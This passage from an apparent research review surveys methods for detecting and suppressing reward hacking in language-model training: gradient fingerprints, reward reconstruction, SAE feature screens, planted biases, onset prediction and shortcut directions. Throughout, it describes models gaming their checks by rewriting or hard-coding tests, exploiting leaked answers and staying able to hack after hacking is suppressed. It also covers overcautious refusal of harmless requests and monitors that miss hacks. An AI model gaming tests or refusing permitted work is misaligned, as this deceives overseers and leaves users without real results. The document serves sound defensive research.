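- **Inoculation prompting** produced no consistent improvement, so the researchers left it out of their results.

The corrections worked least well on the four narrow behaviours from the second search. Even with the best correction for each, only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. Filtering fan fiction out of the DPO data did not fully stop the behaviour from increasing, and the researchers later found a much larger group of similar examples in the SFT data.

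General sycophancy was also hard to reduce. The model was already highly sycophantic before DPO, and stronger reward shaping only returned it to about that level before accuracy started to fall. By contrast, the researchers could easily make a model more playful, but its other abilities declined roughly linearly. They conclude that these corrections work best when the preference data contain a clear and separable signal for the concept.

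### Reconstructing the reward from a trained model

An outside analyst may have neither the preference data nor the reward model. For this case, *IR³* reconstructs a reward from a model's answers before and after training. It rearranges the same formula for the optimal policy so that the reward for an answer is a multiple of the logarithm of the factor by which training changed the answer's probability, plus a constant for each prompt.

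Estimating those probabilities directly would require access to the models' internals, so the method turns the problem into a guessing game. For each prompt, it takes one answer from the trained model and four from the original one. A network R then scores all five and tries to identify the trained model's answer:

P(answer i came from the trained model) = exp(Rᵢ) ÷ Σ exp(Rⱼ)

If the trained model's answer scores 2 and the other four score 0, the network gives that answer a probability of 65%, compared with 20% for a random guess. The constant for each prompt cancels out of this formula, so the network can learn which answers to a prompt deserve more reward, but not whether one prompt earns more than another.

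The researchers tested this on models trained with five known reward models. The rank correlation between the reconstructed and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, although they claim in the introduction that it was at least 0.89 in every case. New models trained on the reconstructed rewards won 46% to 49% of comparisons with the original trained models, where 50% would mean equal quality.

The next step splits the reconstructed reward by feature. The last layer of the network is linear, so an SAE on the activations just before it gives

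R ≈ Σ ωᵢ fᵢ + constant

where fᵢ is the strength of feature i and ωᵢ is the amount that each unit of it adds to the score. Unlike a correlation, ωᵢ measures what a feature contributes to the score. However, the network learns from everything that distinguishes the two models' answers. If training also amplified a hitchhiker feature, the network may use it as a clue and give it a positive weight, even if the original reward did not.

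### Which features count as hacking

So far, *IR³* has used no examples of hacking. To decide which features to remove, it needs about 100 to 500 answers that the researchers already know to be hacked. For each feature, it calculates

Hᵢ = (average contribution on hacked answers − average on ordinary answers) ÷ standard deviation on ordinary answers

A feature counts as a hacking feature if its contribution on hacked answers is positive and Hᵢ is above 2. Suppose a helpfulness feature adds 1.0 to the score of ordinary answers and 1.1 to that of hacked ones, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Its Hᵢ is 0.33, so it stays. Now suppose a feature for repeating the question adds 0.1 to ordinary answers and 0.6 to hacked ones, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Its Hᵢ is 2.5, so it counts as a hacking feature.

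The researchers applied this rule to a model that had learned to write overly long answers and found 22 hacking features, for verbose elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padded lists. For an overly cautious model they found 19, for refusal templates, hedging and safety phrases. The hacked examples determined which features to describe, so the researchers' claim that these results were found "without being told what to look for" is true only of the descriptions. The researchers acknowledge that collecting such examples requires some idea of what hacking looks like, which limits the method for unexpected kinds of hacking. The selection of hacking features is grade 4, although the reconstruction uses no labels.

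With that information, the method works well on known problems. The hacking features' combined contribution identified hacked answers with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.91. For overly long answers, the AUROC was 0.88, compared with 0.79 for a simple heuristic. Retraining models with a penalty on the hacking features reduced the gap between the proxy reward and the gold score from 1.86 to 0.41 in one setting. In the overly cautious model, refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while appropriate refusals of harmful requests rose from 89.8% to 91.2%.

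### Labelling reasoning steps by hand

In *Causal Reward Adjustment*, Song, Song and colleagues (2025) start their search with labelled examples of reward hacking. They studied reward models that score each step of a mathematical solution. One of these models gave 0.973 to a step that required x to be at least 5 and at most −5, which is impossible. They marked steps by hand as hacking if they were wrong but had a high score, and as normal otherwise. They then ran a two-sample test on each SAE feature, much like the one in the Dolci screen, which instead takes its groups from the preference labels already used in training.

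A feature that is strong on every high-scoring step, correct or not, could pass the test, because all of the hacking steps have high scores while the normal group includes steps with low scores. Comparing wrong and correct steps with similarly high scores would avoid this problem.

Song and colleagues correct a score by setting the suspicious feature to each of its typical values in turn, recomputing the score, and averaging the results, weighted by how common each value is. Suppose a feature is present in 20% of steps, and a particular step would score 0.9 with it and 0.4 without it. The adjusted score is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5, whether or not the step contains the feature.

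Using the adjusted scores to choose between possible solutions from three language models raised average accuracy from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K. The correction lowered the scores of hacking steps by only about 0.04 on average, so many of them probably still scored highly. Changing randomly selected features had almost no effect, which suggests the test had found features that influence the score.

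### Refusals as goal and as shortcut

The studies of Dolci and of the overly cautious model both found that preference training had changed how often a model refused requests. *IR³* classified features for refusal templates as hacking because its researchers had supplied examples of excessive refusals. Bhalla and colleagues treated the loss of refusals as the problem and used a refusal direction to restore them. Both decisions make sense in context, but neither came from the features or the reward. Screening preference data or a reward model can identify features associated with higher reward, and sometimes the kinds of prompts where that association holds. To classify a refusal feature as goal-tracking or shortcut-tracking, someone still has to decide which requests the model should refuse.

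## Evidence from gradients and from when behaviours appear

An honest solution and a special-cased program for the same prompt get the same advantage, so GRPO reinforces both. But making a sorting algorithm more likely probably takes different parameter changes than making copied test answers more likely, and the two behaviours may become common at different times during training. Several methods use these differences to separate behaviours that earn the same reward.

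This evidence isn't part of the reward, so the argument about the unnamed features A and B doesn't rule out methods that use it. However, these methods usually only split rollouts or training runs into groups. To decide which group contains the hacks, an analyst still needs to read examples or assume something about how hacking differs from honest learning.

### A gradient fingerprint for each rollout

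In the compact formula for a GRPO update, s₊ averages the parameter changes for all passing rollouts. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, keep these changes separate. Their method, GRIFT, computes a fingerprint for each response in three steps:

1. Find the five layers whose activations differ most from those of the layer before.
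2. Add small trainable matrices, called LoRA adapters, to these layers and keep the rest of the model fixed. Compute the gradient for the response, which gives the direction in which the adapters would have to change to make that response more likely.
3. Multiply the gradient by a fixed random matrix, which compresses it to 1,024 numbers, and scale the result to length 1.

Two responses have similar fingerprints if they would push the model in similar directions. The calculation doesn't use the reward.

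K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, then divides the fingerprints into two groups around two centres. GPT-5.3 reads the 16 responses nearest to each centre and labels each one as a hack, honest or unclear. The cluster with the larger share of honest labels becomes the honest cluster. Every other response gets a score based on its squared distances d from the two centres:

hack score = exp(−d_hack) ÷ (exp(−d_honest) + exp(−d_hack))

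A response with a squared distance of 0.6 from the hack centre and 0.9 from the honest one scores 0.57.

This is a grade 2 method because a model interprets groups that the search has already found. GPT-5.3 is not told what the loophole is, but its instructions come close to naming the concept in advance, since they mention guessing, suspicious patterns and using information that is not in the question.

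GRIFT assumes that the largest division among the fingerprints is between honest work and hacking. Geometry and algebra problems probably also produce different fingerprints. If that difference were larger, K-means would sort the responses by topic, and the labels would be of little use for identifying hacks. Subtracting each prompt's average fingerprint might help, provided that the same prompts produce both honest solutions and hacks.

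### How well the fingerprints work

In the main test, each mathematics problem came with its correct answer disguised as a problem ID. To find out which responses had used this answer, Wang, Pham and colleagues replaced the ID with a wrong answer. If the model then got the problem wrong, they counted the original response as a hack. They measured detection accuracy with F1, which combines the share of flagged responses that are hacks with the share of hacks that are flagged, and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

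| Method | Step 5 | Step 10 | Step 15 | Step 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters of gradient fingerprints (GRIFT) | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| Clusters of activations from the same layers | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| Clusters of text embeddings | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Supervised classifier on activations | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

Up to step 15, gradients did better than activations by 0.06 to 0.12. Response length can't explain the difference, because hacks and honest responses had nearly the same number of words.

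The classifier's result is harder to believe, because it was trained with labels but did worse than clustering the same activations without them. Wang, Pham and colleagues conclude that a linear classifier cannot detect the hacks, but theirs may have overfitted. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that gradients work better than supervised probes in general.

By step 20, about 92% of responses were hacks, but K-means tends to produce groups of similar size. In a test on multiple-choice logic questions, where the shortcut was guessing, a third cluster appeared by step 25 and F1 dropped from 0.83 to 0.77.

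A detector meant to give early warning would have to work with the opposite imbalance, when hacks are still rare. At step 5 of the mathematics run, 109 of 370 responses (29%) were already hacks. If a shortcut appeared in only 2% of rollouts, K-means would probably not separate it into its own cluster.

The judge also overestimated how much of the honest cluster was honest. In a coding test, it labelled 94% to 100% of the examples it was given from that cluster as honest, but replacing the hints showed that the honest share was 55% to 59%. The judge still named the two clusters correctly, since the other cluster's honest share was 9% to 10%.

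On the coding task, GRIFT had an F1 of about 0.8, compared with about 0.1 for a monitor that read the model's reasoning. But the monitor used an older and smaller model than GPT-5.3, so a stronger monitor might have narrowed the gap.

Wang, Pham and colleagues also fine-tuned a partly hacked model on passing responses that GRIFT rated as honest. Its accuracy on mathematics problems without usable hints rose from 30.5% to 37.1%, compared with 32.0% when it was fine-tuned on randomly selected passing responses. A model trained without the leaked answers reached 48.4%, so filtering recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

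### When the direction of learning changes

Fingerprints compare rollouts at one point in training. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead compares two points in the same run. It subtracts the model's original weights from its current ones, which gives a matrix of changes for each part of each layer. A singular value decomposition then splits each matrix into simple patterns, ordered by strength. Each pattern responds to one direction in a layer's input and changes one direction in its output.

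The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the same kind of mathematics problems with leaked answers. They computed the cosine similarity between the output direction of the strongest pattern at step 20 and the one at step 80. In the clean run, the average similarity was around 0.8 in nearly all parts of the model. In the hacking run, it was about 0.2 lower, and in some layers it fell below 0.1.

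The interpretation assumes that honest learning keeps its original direction and that a turn is a sign of a shortcut. Evidence on the first part is mixed:

- *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) found that the leading direction follows a smooth, nearly linear path during reinforcement learning.
- *Learning to Foresee* (2026) found consistently low similarity between the leading directions early in reinforcement learning and at the end.

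A low similarity is therefore not enough to diagnose hacking. The measure also depends on how developers train the model. According to *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration* (2026), the strongest pattern makes up a growing share of the total change early in training, and a larger share when developers train only LoRA adapters.

The shift has at least two other explanations. The hacking run reached a proxy reward of nearly 0.9 within about 50 steps, so the model learned a new behaviour between the two checkpoints. Learning a legitimate skill in the same period might have changed the update's direction just as much.

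The similarity could also depend on how much a model learns after step 20, because the change at step 80 includes everything learned by step 20. If all later learning goes in an unrelated direction, the similarity is 0.8 when the later change is 0.75 times as large as the early change, and 0.6 when it is 1.33 times as large. The gap between the two runs could therefore arise because one model changed more after step 20. To separate these explanations, researchers could compare the hacking run with clean runs that change by the same amount or learn a second skill partway through.

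The weights may turn without the model's features changing. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) extracted the directions of three concepts from a base model's activations and compared them with those from a clean run and a hacking run. All similarities were at least 0.99. Hacking may mostly change how the model uses existing features. If so, probes and SAEs made before training are more likely to keep working afterwards.

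Deng, Huang and colleagues then used a few supervised training steps on clean data to find trusted directions, and restricted all later updates to them. After two passes through the training data, the true reward was between 0.51 and 0.53, whereas under ordinary training it had fallen to 0. This is better evidence that the shortcut needs different directions from the task. A comparison with updates restricted to random directions would make it stronger, since any restriction might slow hacking. The correction also requires clean data, so somebody has to know which examples are free of the loophole. The researchers describe the study as preliminary, and it covers one model and one task.

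### Learning the shortcut first

Image classification researchers had already used the order in which models learn features to find shortcuts. Just Train Twice, a method from 2021, trains a classifier briefly and collects the training images it gets wrong. It then trains a second classifier with more weight on those images. If most photographs of waterbirds show water in the background, the first classifier tends to rely on the background and misclassify waterbirds on land. Its errors therefore identify many of the images where the shortcut fails, without anyone labelling the backgrounds.

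The method works only if the network learns the shortcut before the intended feature and the labels expose the shortcut's failures. Reward hacking can violate both conditions. A program that special-cases the visible tests passes them, so it never appears among the errors. The network can also learn the shortcut after the intended feature, as in the worked example, where honest solutions dominated early and hacks later.

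### Planted biases and their onsets

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied what determines when a shortcut appears. In the kind of training they examined, a judge model scores each answer against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. Their testbed, CHERRL, adds a known bias to the score:

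proxy reward = clean score + 0.5 × b

Here b is 1 if a second judge finds the planted feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The four features were particular words, blessing phrases, praise for the answer itself and a particular format. The clean score works as a gold score, although the judge model that produces it may have its own biases.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on an instruction-following dataset and a medical one, with one bias per run. Six of the eight runs led to hacking. They defined onset as the first step at which two signals were high: the gap between proxy and clean scores, and the share of high-scoring answers with the planted feature. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result.

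They also used an odds ratio to measure how closely each bias was linked to success during the first 60 steps. This is the odds that a successful answer has the feature, divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one has it. A value of 1 means no association.

| Dataset | Planted feature | Odds ratio | Onset step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
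| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Medical | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |

Biases with higher odds ratios generally appeared earlier. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that training reinforces these biases along with good answers, while a bias that conflicts with the task has to make up for the loss in clean score.

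The rank correlation between odds ratio and onset is −0.83. With only six runs, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Both late runs involve self-praise, which may appear late for another reason, such as being rare at first. The researchers think rarity also explains why two of the eight runs never led to hacking.

Another problem is that the odds ratio combines answers from different steps. In a run with an early onset, both the planted feature and the clean score may already be rising by step 60. Later answers would then be more likely to have the feature and more likely to succeed, which would raise the odds ratio even if the feature and success were unrelated at each step. Computing the odds ratio separately for each step and prompt would avoid this.

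### Why the hardest shortcuts to separate may come first

Selection gives another reason to expect the pattern. A feature's initial rate of increase is its covariance with the reward, which here equals its covariance with the clean score plus half its own variance. Suppose 10% of answers have the feature, half of all answers succeed, and the clean score is simplified to 1 for success and 0 for failure.

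| Odds ratio | Covariance with proxy reward | Correlation with clean score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.53 | 0.031 | −0.09 |
| 1.09 | 0.047 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.068 | 0.15 |

A feature with an odds ratio of 3 would spread fastest and correlate positively with the clean score, so even an analyst with a gold score could mistake it for a goal-tracking feature. The conflicting feature in the first row would be easier to identify because it would spread more slowly and correlate negatively with the clean score. The shortcuts that are hardest to separate by correlation may therefore appear first.

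However, the highest odds ratio in the experiment was 1.09, which is close to no association. The runs mainly compare neutral biases with biases that conflict with the task, and none of the planted biases was strongly entangled.

Selection also explains only part of the delay. In the example, a bias with an odds ratio of 0.53 spreads about two-thirds as fast as one with 1.09, so it should take about 1.5 times as long. But on the instruction dataset, self-praise took about four times as long as particular words. Differences in how often the untrained model produced each feature may account for some of the rest.

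How hard a behaviour is to produce can also affect how quickly it spreads. In most of the hacking runs, the share of answers with the planted feature rose by at least 40 percentage points in the 100 steps after onset, but the format spread much more slowly. When asked directly for each feature, the untrained model produced the format in 66% of attempts and the others in 95% to 100%. A slow rise may therefore mean only that the behaviour is hard to produce, as many real skills would be.

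Timing can even depend on the answers that fail. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) simulated training with a simple mathematical model instead of a language model. Let p be the share of responses that the checker accepts and q the share of accepted responses that are hacks. Correctness is then p × (1 − q), which falls when

p × (rate of increase in q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase in p)

The researchers started their simulations with the same p and q and changed only the features of the failing responses. In one condition, correctness soon began to fall as the reward rose, while in another both rose throughout. An update pushes the model away from failing responses as well as towards passing ones, so a shortcut can strengthen only because failing responses lack it. Two features with the same initial correlations among passing responses could therefore have very different onsets.

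Timing is still useful for finding behaviours worth inspecting. Wang, Hao and colleagues built an agent that compares early and late transcripts without access to the clean score or the planted bias. It detected hacking in all six runs and estimated the onset to within 16 steps in all but the slow format run, where it was off by 82. Two monitors that judged each step separately missed the hacking in three runs. Internal signals may appear even earlier. In the runs of Beigi and colleagues, one crossed its threshold about 40 steps before sustained hacking began.

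### How earlier training affects the choice of goal

The order of learning can also affect which of two goals an agent carries into new settings. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained small image-based agents to reach an object in a maze. An agent trained to reach a red cross can learn to pursue red things, crosses or a combination of the two, and it earns the same training reward in each case. This is the same ambiguity as in the yellow gem experiment, but with many more combinations.

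Their first set had 108 agents, each trained on one goal or on two in sequence. They later added agents trained with a distracting second object in the maze, bringing the total to 298. The tests covered all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including colours and shapes the agents had never seen. For each pair, they ran 100 episodes and recorded which object the agent reached first.

The choices were surprisingly consistent. A single score per object correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Three patterns stood out:

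- Shape usually influenced choices more than colour.
- Agents kept valuing features of their first goal after training on a second one.
- If both goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new one.

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a method called latent policy gradients. It uses ten numbers to describe an agent, instead of the 4.8 million parameters in its network. An object's value v is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, and the agent goes to a lone object with probability exp(v) ÷ (1 + exp(v)). The method then simulates how training would change the ten numbers to earn more reward.

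In a simplified version without confusion between features, each training stage raises the goal's value to a fixed target. The stage divides the increase among the goal's features in proportion to their squared salience, where salience measures how readily the agent learns a feature. For example, if the goal's features are shape and colour, and shape is twice as salient as colour, shape gets four-fifths of any increase.

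| Feature | Value after training on a red cross | Value after further training on a red diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Cross | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Diamond | 0.0 | 3.2 |

After the first stage, red already gives the red diamond a value of 1. The second stage adds only 4, so diamond reaches 3.2 instead of the 4.0 it would reach without earlier training. In a new maze with a blue cross and a black diamond, this agent would prefer the cross, even though its most recent goal was a diamond.

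The full method has 57 fitted settings, which all agents share. It predicted choices better than the alternatives that Brown and Young tested, even when they fitted it only to agents with one training stage and tested it on agents with two. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so most of the training history's value for prediction came from which goals the agent had pursued rather than their order.

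The method assumes that an agent's goals are sums of known features and that salience stays the same from one agent to the next. These assumptions fit mazes built from colours and shapes. In a language model, nobody has a complete list of features, and an honest algorithm may not be a sum of simpler ones. Fitting the salience values also required tests that separated the possible goals, so the method uses much more information than a training reward provides. Still, if we know what a model learned earlier and which features it learns easily, we may be able to break ties between features by predicting which explanation of a new reward the model will adopt.

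### Predicting onset before training

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to predict the onset of known hacks before a training run starts. They define onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts are hacks. One of their coding environments lets the model replace the tests, and another shows it example tests that it can special-case.

For each prompt, the simulator tracks the probabilities of a correct solution, a hack and anything else. At each step, it samples simulated rollouts, computes a signal similar to the GRPO advantage and updates the probabilities. Reinforcing a hack on one prompt can also make hacks more likely on others. This is one way hacks can overtake honest solutions, as they did in the earlier worked example.

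The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters. They then predicted onset for a model with 4 billion parameters under eight training plans that differed in prompt order, learning rate and number of rollouts per prompt.

| Prediction from | Average error in median onset | Rank correlation across plans |
|---|---|---|
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of the same plan | 23.5% | 0.67 |

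The simulator had a lower average error than the real runs because onset varies a lot between repeated runs of the same plan, and five runs are too few for a good estimate. For one of the eight plans, both errors were zero, perhaps because hacking never reached 50% and the researchers recorded the last step as the onset. Without that plan, the average error is 12.9% for the simulator and 26.9% for the real runs.

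A higher initial hacking rate did not necessarily lead to an earlier onset. Sampling more rollouts per prompt tended to make onset earlier, probably because the model had more chances to discover a rare hack. Starting with easy problems also made onset earlier. The researchers used the simulator to choose four prompt orders. In real training, onset came 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four standard ones.

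SimHack needs labelled hacks from the reference runs and new runs that use the same prompts, so it is a grade 4 method. It also uses labelled behaviours rather than the model's features. If the model found an unlabelled way to exploit the tests, the simulator would count those rollouts as correct or as "anything else" and leave them out when predicting onset.

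## Testing candidate features with labels and interventions

A feature near the top of a screen's ranking is only a candidate. To count as shortcut-tracking, it should pass two tests:

1. When somebody labels the hacks afterwards, the feature is stronger in hacks than in honest solutions.
2. When somebody weakens the feature, the model hacks less and still solves as many problems honestly.

A feature can pass one test and fail the other. If hacked programs happened to contain more comments, a feature for comments would match the labels, but weakening it wouldn't stop the hacking. Weakening a feature that the model needs for all coding would reduce hacking, but only because the model could no longer write working code.

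Both tests use grade 4 information, so the analyst should fix the list of candidates before looking at any labels.

### Which rollouts to compare

The usual measure for the label test is the AUROC, or AUC, which is the chance that a random hack scores higher than a random rollout from a comparison group, with ties counting as half. The result depends on the comparison group. The table shows three ideal features for the earlier group of eight programs, in which three were honest, two special-cased the tests and three failed.

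| Feature | AUC, hacks against all others | AUC, hacks against honest solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Present only in special-cased programs | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Present only in honest solutions | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Present in every passing program | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The last feature carries no information about hacking, but it scores 0.75 when the comparison includes failures. Screening by reward favours such features, so the candidates it produces should be tested with the stricter comparison, which excludes failures, preferably within the same problem.

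The labels also have to settle whether a failed shortcut counts. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, collected 173,561 coding attempts by Qwen3-8B, which they had told to pass the tests by any means necessary. A judge model marked shortcuts such as editing tests or hard-coding outputs, whether or not they worked. In the part of the data reserved for testing, the share of shortcuts that passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones depended heavily on the environment:

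| Environment | Shortcut attempts | Successful exploits |
|---|---|---|
| The model can edit the test file | 2,478 | 333 (13%) |
| The test file is read-only | 5,466 | 4,304 (79%) |

A feature for attempting a shortcut could therefore correlate positively with reward in one environment and negatively in the other. *From Rebound to Remedy* describes a similar change within single runs. At first, many rollouts rewrote the tests, but most of these failed because the model's own code couldn't pass the new tests. After about 25 steps, the model had learned to replace the tests with print statements, and the hacks began to succeed. A screen in the first few steps would probably have shown a negative correlation between reward and a feature for rewriting tests.

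Jiang and colleagues found that supervised detectors are also affected by whether they are trained on all shortcut attempts or only successful ones. In the editable environment, detectors trained to recognise only successful exploits had AUCs of 0.13 to 0.65 for shortcut attempts, so some usually ranked attempts below honest work. Detectors trained on all attempts reached at least 0.96.

### Scoring a ranking against withheld labels

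The screens of training runs leave open how highly a hack feature would rank. The word-problem runs of Soubki and colleagues contained no hacks, and Yan and colleagues checked their Diplomacy features with human ratings and judge models. A direct test would have six steps:

1. Sample several dozen rollouts per problem from one checkpoint and record only the visible test results.
2. Rank every SAE feature by its within-problem correlation with reward. Fix the ranking and the pooling method before anybody sees a label.
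3. Label the rollouts with hidden tests and a judge, marking attempted and successful shortcuts separately.
4. For each feature, compute the AUC between hacks and honest passes on the same problem, and average over problems.
5. Count how many of the top 50 features have an AUC above 0.8 and how many are below 0.2. Also record where the best shortcut-tracking feature ranks.
6. Repeat the test with samples in which hacks make up 2%, 10% and 50% of passing rollouts.

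The same counts for randomly chosen features with similar activity would show how much the ranking helped. A probe trained on labelled hacks would indicate the best AUC one could reasonably expect.

The top 50 features should include both goal-tracking and shortcut-tracking ones, with the balance shifting as hacks become more common. It is harder to predict whether any SAE feature has an AUC above 0.8, or whether such a feature would rank high enough for someone to read it.

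The data from Jiang and colleagues would suit a first version of this experiment because the test set has 80 attempts per problem in the editable environment and about 200 in the read-only one. An analyst would need to run the attempts through Qwen3-8B with an SAE attached. The attempts all come from one fixed model, so the analyst could test the screen at only one point in training.

The main supervised activation-based detector in the same study had a within-problem AUC of 0.987, and 0.993 among passing attempts in the read-only environment. It is a more useful benchmark than the classifier that GRIFT outperformed, which may have overfitted. But a detector using 22 simple measurements of the final code and tests, without activations, reached 0.985. A feature that matches the labels may therefore add little to what an analyst could learn by inspecting the files.

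### Finding a shortcut in chest X-rays

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with medical images. The work comes from Goodfire, the company that screened the Dolci preference data.

The task was to recognise a collapsed lung. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest drain, a tube clearly visible on an X-ray, so a classifier can learn to look for the tube instead of the disease. In the 1,152 training images, every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and no other patient did, so the labels could not separate the goal from the shortcut.

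The researchers first kept the 120 SAE features, out of 12,288, that best separated images with and without the disease, which corresponds to ranking features by reward. A language model then inspected what each feature highlighted and scored how likely the feature was to be a spurious cue, without seeing any drain labels. It selected 38 features, including some for tubes, electrode leads and image borders. When the instructions mentioned tubes and drains, it selected 24.

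The researchers used images where the selected features were strong or weak to compute eight directions in the classifier's activations. They then trained the classifier with a penalty for changes in its output along these directions. With ordinary training, the classifier was 33.3% accurate on the worst of the four combinations of disease and drain. With balanced training data, it reached 56.0%, and several versions of the automatic method matched or exceeded this.

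The withheld labels confirmed that the method had found the drain. About 98% of the length of the labelled drain direction lay within the span of the eight directions. Eight random directions in the same 768-dimensional space would capture only about 10%.

This is good evidence that a search can find a shortcut without labels for it, but the researchers did use drain labels to balance the 600 images from which they computed the directions, and to choose settings on a validation set. Each test group had only 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by 4 percentage points.

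The language model identified the shortcut using background knowledge that a tube isn't evidence of a collapsed lung; the ranking alone was not enough. Recognising a feature for hard-coded answers may be harder, since ordinary programs also contain constants.

### A shortcut direction built from sentences

*From Rebound to Remedy* names the concept in advance instead of searching for it, so its method is grade 3. The researchers wrote 80 pairs of sentences about shortcuts, none of them involving code. In one pair, the first speaker plans to raise a score for closing support tickets by closing them without fixing anything, and the second plans to fix the underlying problem. Subtracting the average activations of the honest sentences from those of the shortcut sentences gives a direction. Although the sentences are general, they describe gaming a metric, so the researchers still supplied the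 concept themselves.

In small language models that could rewrite the tests for their own code, the direction separated hacks from other rollouts with an AUC of 97.0 out of 100, meaning that the hack scored higher in 97% of pairs of a hack and another rollout. Control directions for verbosity, formality and code style had AUCs between 51 and 57.

Even with an AUC of 97, most alarms can be false. If the scores for hacks and ordinary rollouts follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 5% of ordinary rollouts would catch about 84% of hacks. Among 1,000 rollouts with 20 hacks, this would give 17 correct alarms and 49 false ones.

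The comparison group also included failed solutions, and the controls were easy to outperform. Since every hack in this environment rewrote the tests, a direction that only detected test code might have scored highly too. Comparing the shortcut direction with one for legitimate test-writing would help rule this out.

For the intervention test, the researchers used the direction to adjust rewards before GRPO computed the advantages. This is a form of reward shaping, one of the four corrections that Bhalla and colleagues tried on preference data. Each rollout gets a value z, its shortcut score relative to the group's average, in standard deviations. In the more effective version, rollouts with z above zero receive

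new reward = reward × (1 − 2 ÷ (1 + exp(−z)))

and the others keep their original reward. A hack that would have earned 3.5 with a z of 1 now earns −1.6. The factor is negative for any z above zero, so an honest solution with a slightly above-average shortcut score also loses all of its reward.

| Training | Hack rate, Phi-4-mini | Problems solved, Phi-4-mini | Hack rate, Llama-3.2-3B | Problems solved, Llama-3.2-3B |
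|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Removing the direction while the model writes | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from a judge model | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Penalty from the shortcut direction | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| No access to the tests | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

The researchers measured problem-solving when the models had no access to the tests, so hacks could not raise those figures. The direction passes the intervention test reasonably well, although the models still hacked much more than models trained without the loophole. A second version of the penalty, which subtracts a fixed multiple of z from the reward, did worse than the judge model.

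The paper describes the score as read from the last token of the prompt. Activations there would be identical for all rollouts from that prompt, so the penalty could not distinguish between them. The researchers probably read the score from the response instead, but the description is unclear.

### Forecasting hacks and removing the directions

Beigi and colleagues studied whether a model could judge if a solution is correct, predict if the tests will accept it, and explain how it exploits the tests. They asked the model about a fixed set of known hacks, and judge models scored its answers. Their main score, PRIME, is the share of these hacks for which the model did all three.

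The PRIME score predicted later hacking even when current behaviour looked safe. Checkpoints with a hack rate below 5% but a high score had an average hack rate of 37% twenty steps later. Checkpoints that were already hacking 15% to 30% of the time but had a low score reached only 25%. The predictions used the model's answers to questions, so this result does not show that an internal feature would predict hacking equally well.

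The researchers then copied a checkpoint that was already hacking and closed two of the three loopholes for each copy, leaving a different one open each time. After 60 steps, the remaining loophole accounted for 85% to 91% of the hacks in each copy. The model's ability to explain that loophole started to rise 12 to 17 steps before its use of the loophole did. A feature for one exploit could therefore stop tracking hacking once the designers closed that loophole.

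In another copy, replacing the flawed tests with the gold score reduced the hack rate from 40% to 3%, but the PRIME score stayed at about 0.73. After the flawed tests were restored, the model resumed sustained hacking in 22 steps, compared with 164 in the original run. A drop in hacking after an intervention is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost the ability to hack. A stricter version of the second test would restore the original reward and measure how quickly hacking returns.

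For the intervention test, they computed a direction in the activations for each ability and removed its contribution while the model was writing. If v is a direction of length 1 and h is the activation vector, full removal gives

new h = h − (v · h) v

Removing all three directions lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points, more than removing random directions did. Coding accuracy outside the flawed environment barely changed, from 0.61 to 0.59.

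However, the intervention also reduced the number of "narrow-honest" solutions, which pass the visible tests but only some of the hidden ones, and increased ordinary failures. Beigi and colleagues therefore interpret the result as evidence that the directions influence hacking, not as a usable remedy.

### Hacking and declining to hack look similar

Features for opposite decisions can resemble each other. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) studied a coding agent, Qwen3.5-27B, on problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so that only a hack could pass them. A judge model marked passages where the agent's reasoning concerned hacking and passages where it explicitly declined to hack. The researchers then subtracted the average activations of the rest of the agent's reasoning from those of each kind of passage.

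The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.35, although one might expect them to be opposed. If they have equal length, about 68% of each one's squared length lies in the part they share, and the other 32% lies in the part that distinguishes hacking from declining.

Meek and colleagues suggest that both kinds of passage occur when the agent is making a decision. The passages tend to come late in the agent's reasoning, usually just before it edits a file or runs a command. The shared part may therefore represent finishing the task, or pressure to finish it.

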